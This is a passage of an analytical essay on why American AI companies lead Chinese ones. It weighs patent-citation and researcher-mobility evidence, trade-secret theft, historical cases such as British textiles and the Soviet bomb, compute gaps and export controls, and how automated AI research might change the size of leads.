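In *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations*, Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1992) developed the standard method for testing whether ideas spread more easily near where they originate. For each patent that cited an earlier one, they picked a control patent from the same technical class and about the same date. If the citing patents came from the original inventor's country or city more often than the controls did, ideas probably spread more easily there. The controls account for where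 inventors in a field already live. A chip patent from Silicon Valley would attract many local citations even if ideas spread everywhere at once, because so many chip engineers live there.

Patents were cited disproportionately from within their own country. In one sample, of patents that smaller American research spenders had applied for in 1980, about 70% of the citations from other organisations came from the United States, compared with 60% of the controls. The local effect was larger in relative terms. For university patents from the same year, 6.9% of outside citations came from the same metropolitan area, compared with 1.1% of the controls. Both effects were clearest in the first years after an invention, as one would expect if distance and borders delay ideas rather than stop them.

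In *Patent citations and the geography of knowledge spillovers*, Thompson and Fox-Kean (2005) objected that the technical classes were too broad. The class for robots, for example, could pair a surgical robot with one that paints cars, even though their makers might live in different places. When Thompson and Fox-Kean matched patents by narrower classes, the city and state effects disappeared, but the country effect remained.

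*Knowledge spillovers and patent citations* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2019) repeated this test on far more patents. The table shows how often, under the strictest matching, citing patents and their controls came from the same place as the original American patent.

| Original patent granted in | Same country: citing patents | Same country: controls | Same metropolitan area: citing patents | Same metropolitan area: controls |
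|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 66.4% | 61.3% | 8.1% | 7.3% |
| 2006 | 78.0% | 58.1% | 14.1% | 9.4% |

For the 1976 patents, the metropolitan difference was small enough to be due to chance, which supports Thompson and Fox-Kean. By 2006 the metropolitan difference was clear, and the country difference had grown from 5 percentage points to 20. The internet evidently didn't make American inventors cite foreign work as readily as American work.

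These comparisons still don't separate the effect of borders from that of distance, since most foreign inventors are also far away. *Geographic Constraints on Knowledge Spillovers* (Singh and Marx, 2012) separates them by estimating how country, state, metropolitan area and distance together affected the chance of a citation. It uses nearly 14 million pairs of patents, about 4 million of them real citations. With distance held constant, an inventor was 1.42 times as likely to cite a late-1970s patent from the same country as a foreign one. For patents from 2000 to 2004, the ratio was 1.66. The corresponding ratio for states fell from 1.38 to 1.15 over the same period.

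Singh and Marx also compared the citations that inventors supplied with those that patent examiners added. The inventors' citations showed a strong country effect, while those of the examiners, who look for relevant work wherever it comes from, showed none. This is probably the best evidence in the study, because if domestic patents were more relevant in some way that the technical classes missed, examiners should have favoured them too. Thompson (2006), who had proposed this comparison in another paper on patent citations, found that local effects faded with time but national borders remained a barrier.

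Not all researchers have found that borders have become more important. Griffith, Lee and Van Reenen, whose work Kwon and colleagues mention, measured how soon patents were cited and found that foreigners were catching up with domestic inventors. Time to citation is closer to the foreign lag than a count of citations is, although their data stop in 1999.

A border effect of this size would explain only part of the American lead. If a foreign company takes 1.66 times as long as a domestic one to pick up an idea, an idea that reaches a domestic rival in three months would reach a foreign one in about five. The national lead would then be less than twice as long as the company's lead, which is well short of the observed ratio.

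But OpenAI and Anthropic are in the same metropolitan area as well as the same country. In a version of the model that left out distance, Singh and Marx estimated that being in the same country raised the chance of a citation by 77%, being in the same state by a further 41%, and being in the same metropolitan area by a further 77%. Multiplied together, these effects make someone in the same metropolitan area about 4.4 times as likely to cite a patent as someone abroad, which is within the observed range of three to six. The match may be a coincidence, because a chance of citation isn't a delay in months, but it suggests that a good part of what looks like a national advantage could be local.

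### Patents in AI

AI inventors also strongly prefer to cite domestic work. *Owning the Intelligence* (Santarlasci, Rungi and colleagues, 2025) counted citations to AI patents granted from 2010 to 2023. Among the five largest sources of such patents, 80% of American citations went to American patents and 73% of Chinese citations went to Chinese ones. Another 17% of Chinese citations went to American patents, while only 3% of American citations went to Chinese ones.

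These shares depend partly on how many patents each country has. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *AI Patents in the United States and China*. For Chinese inventors, their measure is:

relative propensity = (citations to US patents ÷ number of US patents) ÷ (citations to Chinese patents ÷ number of Chinese patents)

A value of one means that Chinese inventors are as likely to cite any given American patent as any given Chinese one. The measure has risen since about 2005, as has the equivalent measure for American inventors citing Chinese patents. Fang and colleagues therefore find little sign that the two countries' AI research is separating, despite their political rivalry. Chinese AI inventors rely on American patents more than other Chinese inventors do, while American AI inventors cite Chinese patents less than other American inventors do.

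This seems to conflict with the growing home bias that Kwon and colleagues found. But their data end in 2015 and treat all foreign countries as one group, so Chinese inventors could have been learning more from the United States while the average foreigner fell behind. The title of *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* (2026), a study of citation networks, suggests a similar trend. Fewer barriers would help Chinese companies catch up, but American companies would gain less if they don't follow Chinese work.

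Santarlasci and colleagues also tested what predicts citations between pairs of countries. In a simple model, doubling the distance between two countries cut citations by about a third. The drop was only about 5% once the model included economic size, research spending and AI patenting, while a common language still raised citations by more than half. Language may therefore matter more than the width of the Pacific, and Chinese researchers routinely read English, while few Americans read Chinese.

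This evidence leaves out the training methods that frontier companies keep secret. The largest holders of American AI patents include IBM and Microsoft, neither of which builds the strongest models. Patent offices also usually publish an application 18 months after filing, which is about three times as long as the American lead. The studies therefore measure how borders affect ideas that companies were willing to reveal. Secrets depend more on personal contact to spread, so borders probably slow them more than they slow those ideas.

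### Researchers between China and the United States

California law lets a researcher leave OpenAI for a Chinese company as easily as for Anthropic, but few do. This matters because many AI researchers come from China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 took their first degree there. *Beyond Ethics* (2025), a paper on medical AI, puts the American share at 18%. It also reports that 91% of Chinese graduates were still in the United States five years after graduating.

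About a quarter of scientists of all kinds who trained in the United States eventually leave, according to *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were working at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 of them still worked at American institutions.

If 13 of 100 leave over six years, about 2.3% leave each year. Suppose 50 people at an American company know an idea, 20 of them are Chinese, and those 20 leave at this rate, always for a Chinese AI company. On average, the first of them would take the idea to China after about 26 months. By the earlier estimate, one of 50 people at DeepMind would join Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI after 3.2 months. An idea would therefore take about eight times as long to reach China through job moves as to reach a domestic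 rival. If returns to China doubled, an idea would still take about four times as long.

The calculation is crude, because many of the 100 researchers worked at universities and people of other nationalities can move to China too. But it suggests that job moves favour domestic rivals much more than one would expect from patents.

Several prominent researchers have recently moved from American AI companies to Chinese ones. Yonghui Wu left Google in early 2025 to lead basic AI research at ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok. In December 2025 Tencent named Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher known for his work on AI agents, as its chief AI scientist. Zhou Hao reportedly left Google DeepMind for Alibaba in early 2026. One such researcher can bring a lot of knowledge, but even Meta's large group of hires took about nine months to produce a competitive model.

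People who returned earlier may have mattered more. Yang Zhilin earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and did research at Google before he founded Moonshot in Beijing. He brought home first-rate training and contacts, but he can't have learned OpenAI's current methods there.

Chinese companies also depend less than they once did on people returning from abroad. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, while roughly a quarter had done so in the United States. *The First Compute Arms Race* (2025), a history of weather forecasting that draws comparisons with AI, therefore slightly overstates the case when it describes DeepSeek's staff as entirely domestic. A company like this can build a strong model without recruiting in California,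 but its staff have fewer former colleagues there to ask when something goes wrong.

Both governments have made it harder for people to move between countries. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and founders to avoid travelling to the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred the founders of Manus, an AI agent company that Meta was buying, from leaving the country. China has also tried to attract foreigners by introducing a visa for young scientists and engineers in October 2025.

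Since 2020, the United States has refused visas to many graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military. In May 2025 it announced that it would "aggressively revoke" the visas of some Chinese students, though President Trump later said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers.

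Restrictions on Chinese researchers affect the American lead differently depending on which country imposes them. If China stops its researchers from travelling, they hear less about what American companies are doing, and the lead may last longer. If the United States makes Chinese researchers leave, they take their knowledge with them. In 1955 the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a co-founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, who then led the development of China's first missiles.

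### Stolen secrets

The clearest court case about AI secrets and China involves Linwei Ding, who was a software engineer at Google. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied confidential text about Google's AI chips, and the software that makes thousands of them work together, into a notes program on his work laptop. He then turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. While still employed by Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

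The case illustrates how the law differs when secrets go abroad. A company whose secrets go to an American rival usually has to sue, and xAI's suit against OpenAI failed. When someone steals secrets to benefit a foreign government, the Justice Department can prosecute for economic espionage, which carries up to 15 years in prison for each count. That penalty should deter some people who might carelessly take files to a competitor in San Francisco from taking them to a foreign government.

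Even so, almost four years passed between Ding's first uploads and the verdict, and Google didn't discover the theft while he was uploading the files. It is also unclear how much a Chinese company could have done with them, because many were about hardware that only Google has, and they did not include a trained model or complete instructions for building one. The case proves that an insider could take a lot of valuable material, but it is weak evidence that theft has shortened the American lead. Successful spies don't usually end up in court, so we can't tell from the public record how common they are.

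### Britain's textile machines

In the eighteenth century, Britain tried to keep its inventions and the people who understood them from leaving the country. From 1719 it punished anyone who recruited artisans to work abroad, and from 1774 it banned the export of tools for making cotton and linen cloth. Parliament lifted the restrictions on artisans in 1824 and on machinery in 1843.

Richard Arkwright patented his water-powered spinning machine in 1769. After a court cancelled his patents in 1785, British rivals could copy it freely, and by 1788 Britain had more than 140 mills of his type. In Rhode Island, the merchant Moses Brown had bought spinning machines based on British designs but couldn't get them to work properly until Samuel Slater arrived. Slater had been an apprentice to one of Arkwright's partners, and had left England in 1789 without telling the authorities his trade. By the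 end of 1790 he had rebuilt the machines from memory and had them spinning.

This resembles AI in that Brown had something like codified knowledge, in the form of a machine, but needed Slater's tacit knowledge to make it work. Slater succeeded 21 years after Arkwright's patent, a very long lag, but the border may not have caused all of it. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that an Arkwright mill returned about 40% a year in Britain, 9% in France and less than 1% in India, because the machines saved labour and British labour was expensive. Many foreigners may have understood the machines well enough but had little reason to buy them. This explanation fits AI badly, because Chinese AI companies plainly want the best models.

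Britain's cotton machinery secrets leaked, as Kokotajlo pointed out, but Britain remained the world's largest cotton manufacturer throughout the nineteenth century because its companies kept improving their machines while others copied the old ones. An American AI lead could survive leaks in the same way, though a secret that would have stayed valuable for decades in 1790 might now lose its value in months.

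### The Soviet bomb

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of spying on the Manhattan Project, reports that Soviet spies had supplied about 10,000 pages of technical material by then. Two of them, the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, independently passed on the design of the plutonium bomb. Getting the design from two sources reassured Soviet scientists that it wasn't an FBI trick, and they copied it for their first test.

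The Soviets also learned a great deal from the Smyth Report, the US government's official history of the atomic bomb project, published days after Hiroshima. It left out important details but revealed which general methods had worked. Spies supplied some of those details.

The Soviet Union still took four years to build its bomb. Most of the work was producing the plutonium, which required uranium ore, reactors and thousands of trained people. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, spying probably sped up the Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union could have built one within a few years without it. Spies also struggled to pass on tacit knowledge. Some former spies had worked on the American project and could have worked for the Soviets as scientists, but the Soviets didn't fully trust them.

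British scientists had worked openly on the American bomb at Los Alamos, which gave them experience the Soviets lacked. In 1946 the United States ended nearly all such cooperation by law, even with allies. Britain didn't test its own bomb until October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. Experienced people evidently mattered less than the money and industry needed to produce the material for a bomb.

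AI resembles this case if the scarce input is computing power, which a spy can't carry. It differs in that stolen AI secrets become outdated quickly, while a bomb design from 1945 was just as destructive in 1949. A thief who stole the best AI model of late 2022 and took four years to use it would have something far worse than the models anyone can download free today. The thief therefore has to use stolen secrets quickly and keep stealing new ones. On the other hand, a thief with enough chips could run a stolen model almost immediately. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* predicts that spying will matter more if progress depends on new ideas than if it comes mainly from making models larger.

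### Country, city or alliance

Google DeepMind makes it harder to call a lead in AI American, because its staff in London and California build the same models. A DeepMind researcher in London can read a California colleague's code within seconds, but an Anthropic researcher in San Francisco can't. Singh and Marx excluded citations within a company, so the border effect they measured doesn't apply to exchanges inside DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also have London offices, so researchers there can change employers without leaving the country and are in much the same job market as researchers in San Francisco.

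Perhaps the lead belongs to the San Francisco area, along with a few foreign offices. OpenAI and Anthropic are both in the city, and Google's and Meta's headquarters are less than an hour's drive away. AI patents, which cover everything from speech recognition to factory robots, are much less concentrated than the companies that train the strongest models. Fang and colleagues find that about half of new American AI patents now come from outside the ten places that led at the start.

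Location alone doesn't keep a company at the frontier, however. In July 2026, Meta's and Google's released models were weaker than Moonshot's, even though both companies are near OpenAI and Anthropic. In China, Moonshot and Z.ai are in Beijing, while Alibaba and DeepSeek are more than 1,000 kilometres away in Hangzhou, yet all four have had the best Chinese model at some point since 2024. Being close together probably matters less to these companies because their models are open. It may matter more to American companies, which keep more secret.

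Leads in AI seem less likely to belong to alliances than to countries. France is an ally of the United States, and its company Mistral has American investors and founders who worked at DeepMind and Meta. If knowledge spread freely among allies, Mistral should be much closer to OpenAI than Chinese companies are, but the strongest models outside the United States are Chinese. Patents suggest that Europeans learn a great deal from Americans without forming a network of their own. Santarlasci and colleagues found that Europeans cited American AI patents nearly three times as often as patents from the European Union. EU membership did not measurably increase citations between two countries once the model allowed for their size and strength in AI.

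The country is still the right unit for questions about control, because the US government has powers that San Francisco lacks, such as denying a visa or prosecuting a spy. In 1946 it was also able to stop sharing nuclear information with Britain, even though British scientists had contributed to the research. But the city may better explain why OpenAI and Anthropic learn from each other so quickly. Their histories can't show whether the city or the country matters more, because both companies have always been in the same place. If a company in New York or Boston stayed within weeks of them for several years without a large office in California, that would be good evidence that the country matters more.

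## Computing power as another explanation of the national lead

American AI companies might stay ahead of Chinese ones simply because each can buy far more computing power. If so, the United States would still lead even if new training methods reached Chinese companies as quickly as they reached other American ones. Similar amounts of compute at the top American companies would also keep their leads over one another short. By a rough calculation, the difference in compute is large enough to explain the whole six-month gap between the two countries, but it can't explain why Moonshot overtook Google in July 2026.

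### How much less compute China has

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while Google alone owned about 25%. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and computers that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* instead counts chips by where they ended up and finds that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

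Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about two million, slightly more than OpenAI alone was using.

China can't easily make up the difference with its own chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and Epoch AI expects Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of that memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

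DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also blamed compute, telling investors in May 2026 that China was six to eighteen months behind the US mainly because of limited computing power rather than talent, according to Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*. One of DeepSeek's investors confirmed the leaked transcript of the meeting to 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*. *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a summary of the meeting, mentions the equivalent of 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips and an effort to catch up using a twentieth of the compute. Since he was talking to investors, Liang had a reason to describe the problem as one that money could help solve.

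### What 809 models show

The most detailed statistical case for compute comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. They then estimated this equation:

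ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

- y is the model's score as a fraction, corrected for lucky guesses. The left side is the log-odds of a right answer, which can keep rising as the score approaches 100%.
- β₀ is the baseline, set by small developers in the earliest period.
- c is training compute, calculated as 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens in the training data. β is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute.
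- δ is the effect of the period in which the model came out. It stands for progress that all developers share.
- ν is the effect of the developer, the "secret sauce" of the title.
- ε is whatever remains, such as an unusually good or bad training run.

The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Dividing any other effect by β and raising 10 to the result converts that effect into an equivalent multiple of compute. For instance, models from the last period have a δ of 0.69, and 10^(0.69 ÷ 0.79) is about 7.5, so shared progress had the same effect as about 7.5 times as much compute.

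Compute matters most among the best models. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%. The best in the last period was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6% and used about 5,000 times more compute. GPT-4.5's log-odds were 2.5 higher. The extra compute accounts for a gain of 2.9, shared progress for 0.7, and the change of developer for 0.3. The leftover term subtracts 1.3, because GPT-4.5 was less efficient compared with OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B was compared with Meta's. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, and that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to it.

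Away from the frontier, methods matter more. In the headline result, developer effects explain 14–18% of the differences between models, and up to 34% in some samples limited to major developers. The compute that major developers needed to score 15% fell 50-fold over the period. Followers can therefore reach the leader's old level with much less compute than the leader used.

If American companies shared knowledge that Chinese companies lacked, the American companies should get better results from the same compute. The table allows a rough check by converting the study's coefficients into compute factors. A developer with a factor of 10 does as well as a small developer with ten times as much compute.

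| Developer | Country | Efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | United States | 61 |
| Microsoft | United States | 60 |
| 01.AI | China | 23 |
| xAI | United States | 13 |
| OpenAI | United States | 10 |
| Anthropic | United States | 8.7 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | China | 7.0 |
| Google | United States | 6.2 |
| Meta | United States | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek | China | 2.3 |

The order doesn't follow nationality. 01.AI, a Beijing company, ranks ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Alibaba ranks ahead of Google and Meta. But the estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are very imprecise, and the order changes among the 61 larger models from major developers. In that group, xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google come first, followed by the three Chinese developers, with Meta and Nvidia last. That looks more like an American advantage, although DeepSeek is almost level with Google.

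### Problems with the estimates

Some of the compute figures are doubtful. OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4.5's training compute, so Mertens and colleagues relied on an outsider's estimate. Without such estimates, the best model in the data is DeepSeek's V3. Compute is still the largest contributor to progress, though the published contributions for that version of the analysis don't add up to the stated total.

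The study's figure for DeepSeek also looks wrong. The study puts V3's training compute at 10^25.8 operations, but Epoch AI puts R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, at 4 × 10^24, about a sixteenth as much. The study probably counted all of V3's 671 billion parameters, although the model uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Correcting this would make V3 look much more efficient, and DeepSeek might no longer be last in the table.

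The 5,000-fold increase overstates how fast the frontier grew. The study's best model in its first period was Llama 2 70B, but OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much stronger model, four months earlier. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.

The data also end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, which are now the most capable. When Mertens and colleagues added ten of them, frontier progress depended less on training compute, though compute remained the largest factor. Their analysis relied on one main test, but a version using competition mathematics gave a similar result, with compute accounting for about three quarters of frontier performance.

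More basically, the equation can't detect the kind of lead this thesis is about. Each developer has one fixed effect for the whole two and a half years, and each period lasts nine to twelve months. If American companies learned a method in January 2023 and Chinese companies learned it that July, both dates would fall within the study's first period, so the period effect couldn't show who had the method first. The six-month American lead would go partly into the developer effects and partly into the leftover term, ε.

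### Making up for a tenfold gap

In April 2026 Epoch AI asked whether companies with a tenth of the compute of frontier companies could compete with them. Several Chinese developers are in roughly this position. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. To compete, such a company needs something that helps it more than it helps the leader, because a trick that doubles the efficiency of both still leaves a tenfold gap.

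Inventing better methods probably won't make up for having fewer chips. A shortage of chips pushes companies towards ideas that save compute, such as DeepSeek's MLA. But most of the compute AI companies use for research goes to experiments, so a company with more chips can test more ideas. It can usually pay researchers more too. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

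Copying helps, but Epoch AI doubts that it helps by a factor of ten. It cites an economic estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. Epoch AI admits that this is far from a measure of AI capability. More directly, MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't spared them from having to find out which methods work.

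Distillation favours followers most clearly, because a leader has no stronger model to learn from. But Epoch AI estimates a several-fold gain in efficiency, which would shrink a tenfold gap in compute without closing it. It concludes that companies with so little compute probably can't compete at the frontier, though it admits that the evidence is limited and that a breakthrough could change this.

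A follower can fail to close the gap and still be only a few months behind. Suppose it knows everything the leader knows, and its compute grows at the same rate from a lower level. Its lag is then:

lag in years = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(yearly growth factor of effective compute)

Effective compute here means compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Mertens and colleagues' factor of 7.5 for shared progress is equivalent to about 3.5 a year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth in effective compute of about 14-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold gap puts the follower ten and a half months behind. If distillation makes the follower three times as efficient, the gap shrinks to five and a half months.

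That is close to the observed six months, even though the foreign lag in this calculation is zero. The match isn't strong evidence for the compute account, because other reasonable inputs give anything from three months to over a year. But it does mean that we can learn almost nothing about how quickly ideas spread across the Pacific from the length of the American lead alone.

Compute can also lengthen the foreign lag. Suppose two companies hear a rumour that one of five training recipes works. The company with more compute can test a recipe in a week, so it finds the right recipe in three weeks on average. The other has a tenth of the compute and needs 30 weeks. It appears to have learned the method about six months later, though both companies heard the rumour on the same day.

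Whether a gap in compute produces a lasting gap in capability depends partly on how capability is measured. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a leader with a follower whose effective compute grows exponentially but more slowly. It proves that on any measure with a ceiling, such as a test with a maximum score of 100%, the gap between them eventually disappears. On a measure without a ceiling, the gap generally persists unless the measure rises extremely slowly with compute.

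For example, suppose the leader and the follower start level, and the leader's effective compute grows 14-fold a year while the follower's grows fourfold. After three years the leader has 43 times as much. If capability rises by one point with every tenfold increase in effective compute, the leader is then 1.6 points ahead, and its lead grows by about half a point a year. Yet both may score nearly 100% on an ordinary test. Chinese companies could therefore catch up on today's benchmarks while falling further behind in, say, the length of the projects their models can finish.

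### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies have got around some American chip restrictions by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. On 19 November 2026 the United States began to restrict such rentals too. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau said the aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid existing limits (BIS, 2026).

Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced American chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100s, which is less than 4% of the 20,000 chips in Liang's transcript. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get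 a licence or risk losing access to future exports.

Overseas Nvidia chips were reportedly crucial to developing Moonshot's Kimi K3. The company usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to unnamed people cited in The Business Times.

Longer intervals between releases would leave Moonshot further behind on average, even without any change in what it knows. Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind the American frontier on the day it was announced. If Moonshot releases an equally competitive model every six months, it will be 7.4 months behind on average, compared with 10.4 months if it releases one every year.

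These predictions are anonymous, the rule is a few weeks old, and Moonshot may find other chips or train more efficiently. But Moonshot seems to be planning as though compute limits how fast it can move, which suggests that American know-how is not all it lacks.

### Compute inside one country

The same reasoning applies between American companies. If one of them had ten times more compute than its domestic rivals, it could keep a lead of several months even if its researchers told those rivals everything. But no American company had that much of an advantage at the end of 2025. The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates of the compute that five companies were using, and the lag behind OpenAI that the formula above predicts.

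| Company | Compute in use, in H100 equivalents | Predicted lag behind OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | — |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 2 weeks |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 1.7 months |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 2.5 months |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 4.7 months |

The prediction for Anthropic fits the usual gap of one to two months between the top two American companies. These short leads seem to come from shared researchers and gossip, but similar chip budgets could also explain them. xAI's position roughly fits too, since its best model in July 2026 was weaker than Kimi K3.

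Computing power doesn't explain Google's position. Google probably had nearly as much compute as OpenAI, yet in July it was more than five months behind the frontier and had just fallen behind Moonshot, which almost certainly has far less. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from about 1.0 to 2.5 million, but even the lower figure implies a lag of only two and a half months. Anthropic also caught up with OpenAI using less compute. How a company uses its chips and how often it releases models must therefore matter a lot.

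A single American company could still pull ahead of the others. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If their computing power grew at those rates from an equal start, Anthropic would need eight years to build a tenfold advantage, so the difference in growth alone is unlikely to give it a long lead.

A shortage of chips might do so sooner. The leading AI companies use only a fraction of the world's AI compute, so their use has been able to grow faster than the total supply. Epoch AI expects that they may use a much larger share within a few years, and their growth would then depend more on how many chips the industry makes. A company that secured more chips would leave fewer for its rivals. Long cloud contracts already reserve a lot of capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic, so a lasting lead for the two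 of them over other American companies is more plausible than one for either alone.

### Telling compute and knowledge apart

The most useful study would repeat Mertens and colleagues' regression with reasoning models, figures for compute supplied by the companies themselves, and a separate effect for each country in each quarter. If American models still scored higher than Chinese models trained at the same time with the same compute, American companies would probably know something that Chinese companies didn't. If the difference disappeared, compute would be enough to explain the lead. The study would also have to allow for distillation, because a Chinese model trained on Claude's answers benefits from Anthropic's compute as well as its own developer's.

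Researchers could also test whether computing power or shared local knowledge better explains the lead by studying companies that have only one of the two. A San Francisco start-up founded by people from OpenAI, but with no more chips than Moonshot, would have the local knowledge but not the computing power. If several such start-ups stayed closer to the frontier than Moonshot does, that would favour the shared-knowledge explanation. To make this comparison, researchers would need to know how many chips Moonshot uses, including those it rents abroad.

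Changes in export policy offer another test, because they affect how many chips Chinese companies can get but not who works with whom in California. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier for sellers in the United States to apply to sell China the H200, a more advanced chip than the H100. Exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). If shipments on that scale arrived and the American lead hardly changed, that would be strong evidence against computing power as the explanation.

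The November rule should have the opposite effect, but American companies have been making distillation harder at the same time. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is already late partly because of those safeguards, and the chip rule could delay it further, so we won't be able to tell from its release date which mattered more. It would be better to compare Chinese companies that rent many chips abroad with those that train mostly at home, since both face the same safeguards. If only the companies that rent abroad fall further behind in 2027, compute is the likely cause.

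## What changes when AI does the research

American AI companies learn much of what they know about each other's methods from people who change jobs, talk to friends and remember which experiments failed. If AI systems take over the research, fewer people will have anything to pass on, and one company might keep a lead that rivals would close within weeks today. Automated research could also start a takeoff, and how long it lasted would determine whether a company or a country held the lead.

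### The length of a takeoff

Suppose, for illustration, that the domestic lag is two months, the foreign lag is seven, and every company's takeoff lasts T months. If one American company begins its takeoff on 1 January, its American rivals begin theirs on 1 March and foreign companies begin theirs on 1 August.

| T | Leader finishes | American rivals by then | Foreign companies by then | Locality |
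|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 February | A month from starting | Six months from starting | One company |
| 4 months | 1 May | Halfway through | Three months from starting | One country |
| 24 months | 1 January, two years on | 22 months in | 17 months in | Worldwide |

With these lags, the takeoff is national only if it lasts between two and seven months, which is long enough for domestic rivals to join but too short for foreign ones.

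Companies that join a takeoff could still fall far behind. Suppose effective compute grows steadily by a factor of a trillion during the takeoff. In the 24-month case, American rivals would be a factor of 10 behind when the leader finished, and foreign companies a factor of about 3,000. In the four-month case, even the American rivals would be a factor of a million behind. A leader that could quickly turn such an advantage into power might not give the others time to finish.

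The example also holds the lags fixed, while automation would probably change both of them.

### How far automation has gone

In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models rated the work, which people still supervised.

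This is a share of the work, and it can rise a lot without making research much faster, because the tasks people still have to do limit the overall speed. Suppose Claude does 26% of a project instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, one task after another. The project then finishes only 1.35 times as fast. If Claude does 90%, the project finishes ten times as fast.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. This ratio measures effort rather than progress, since an agent can spend a whole day on a bad idea. In over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four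 to eight hours, people had to step in at least once, and agents did very little high-level planning.

In November, OpenAI published a second post with the main title *Research acceleration* (2026). In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the programming tasks for the software that runs finished models.

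OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to give agents, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's 26%. It may overstate how much of a researcher's job agents can do, because researchers keep some of the hardest work for themselves. It may also understate how fast agents are improving, if researchers give them harder tasks as the agents get better.

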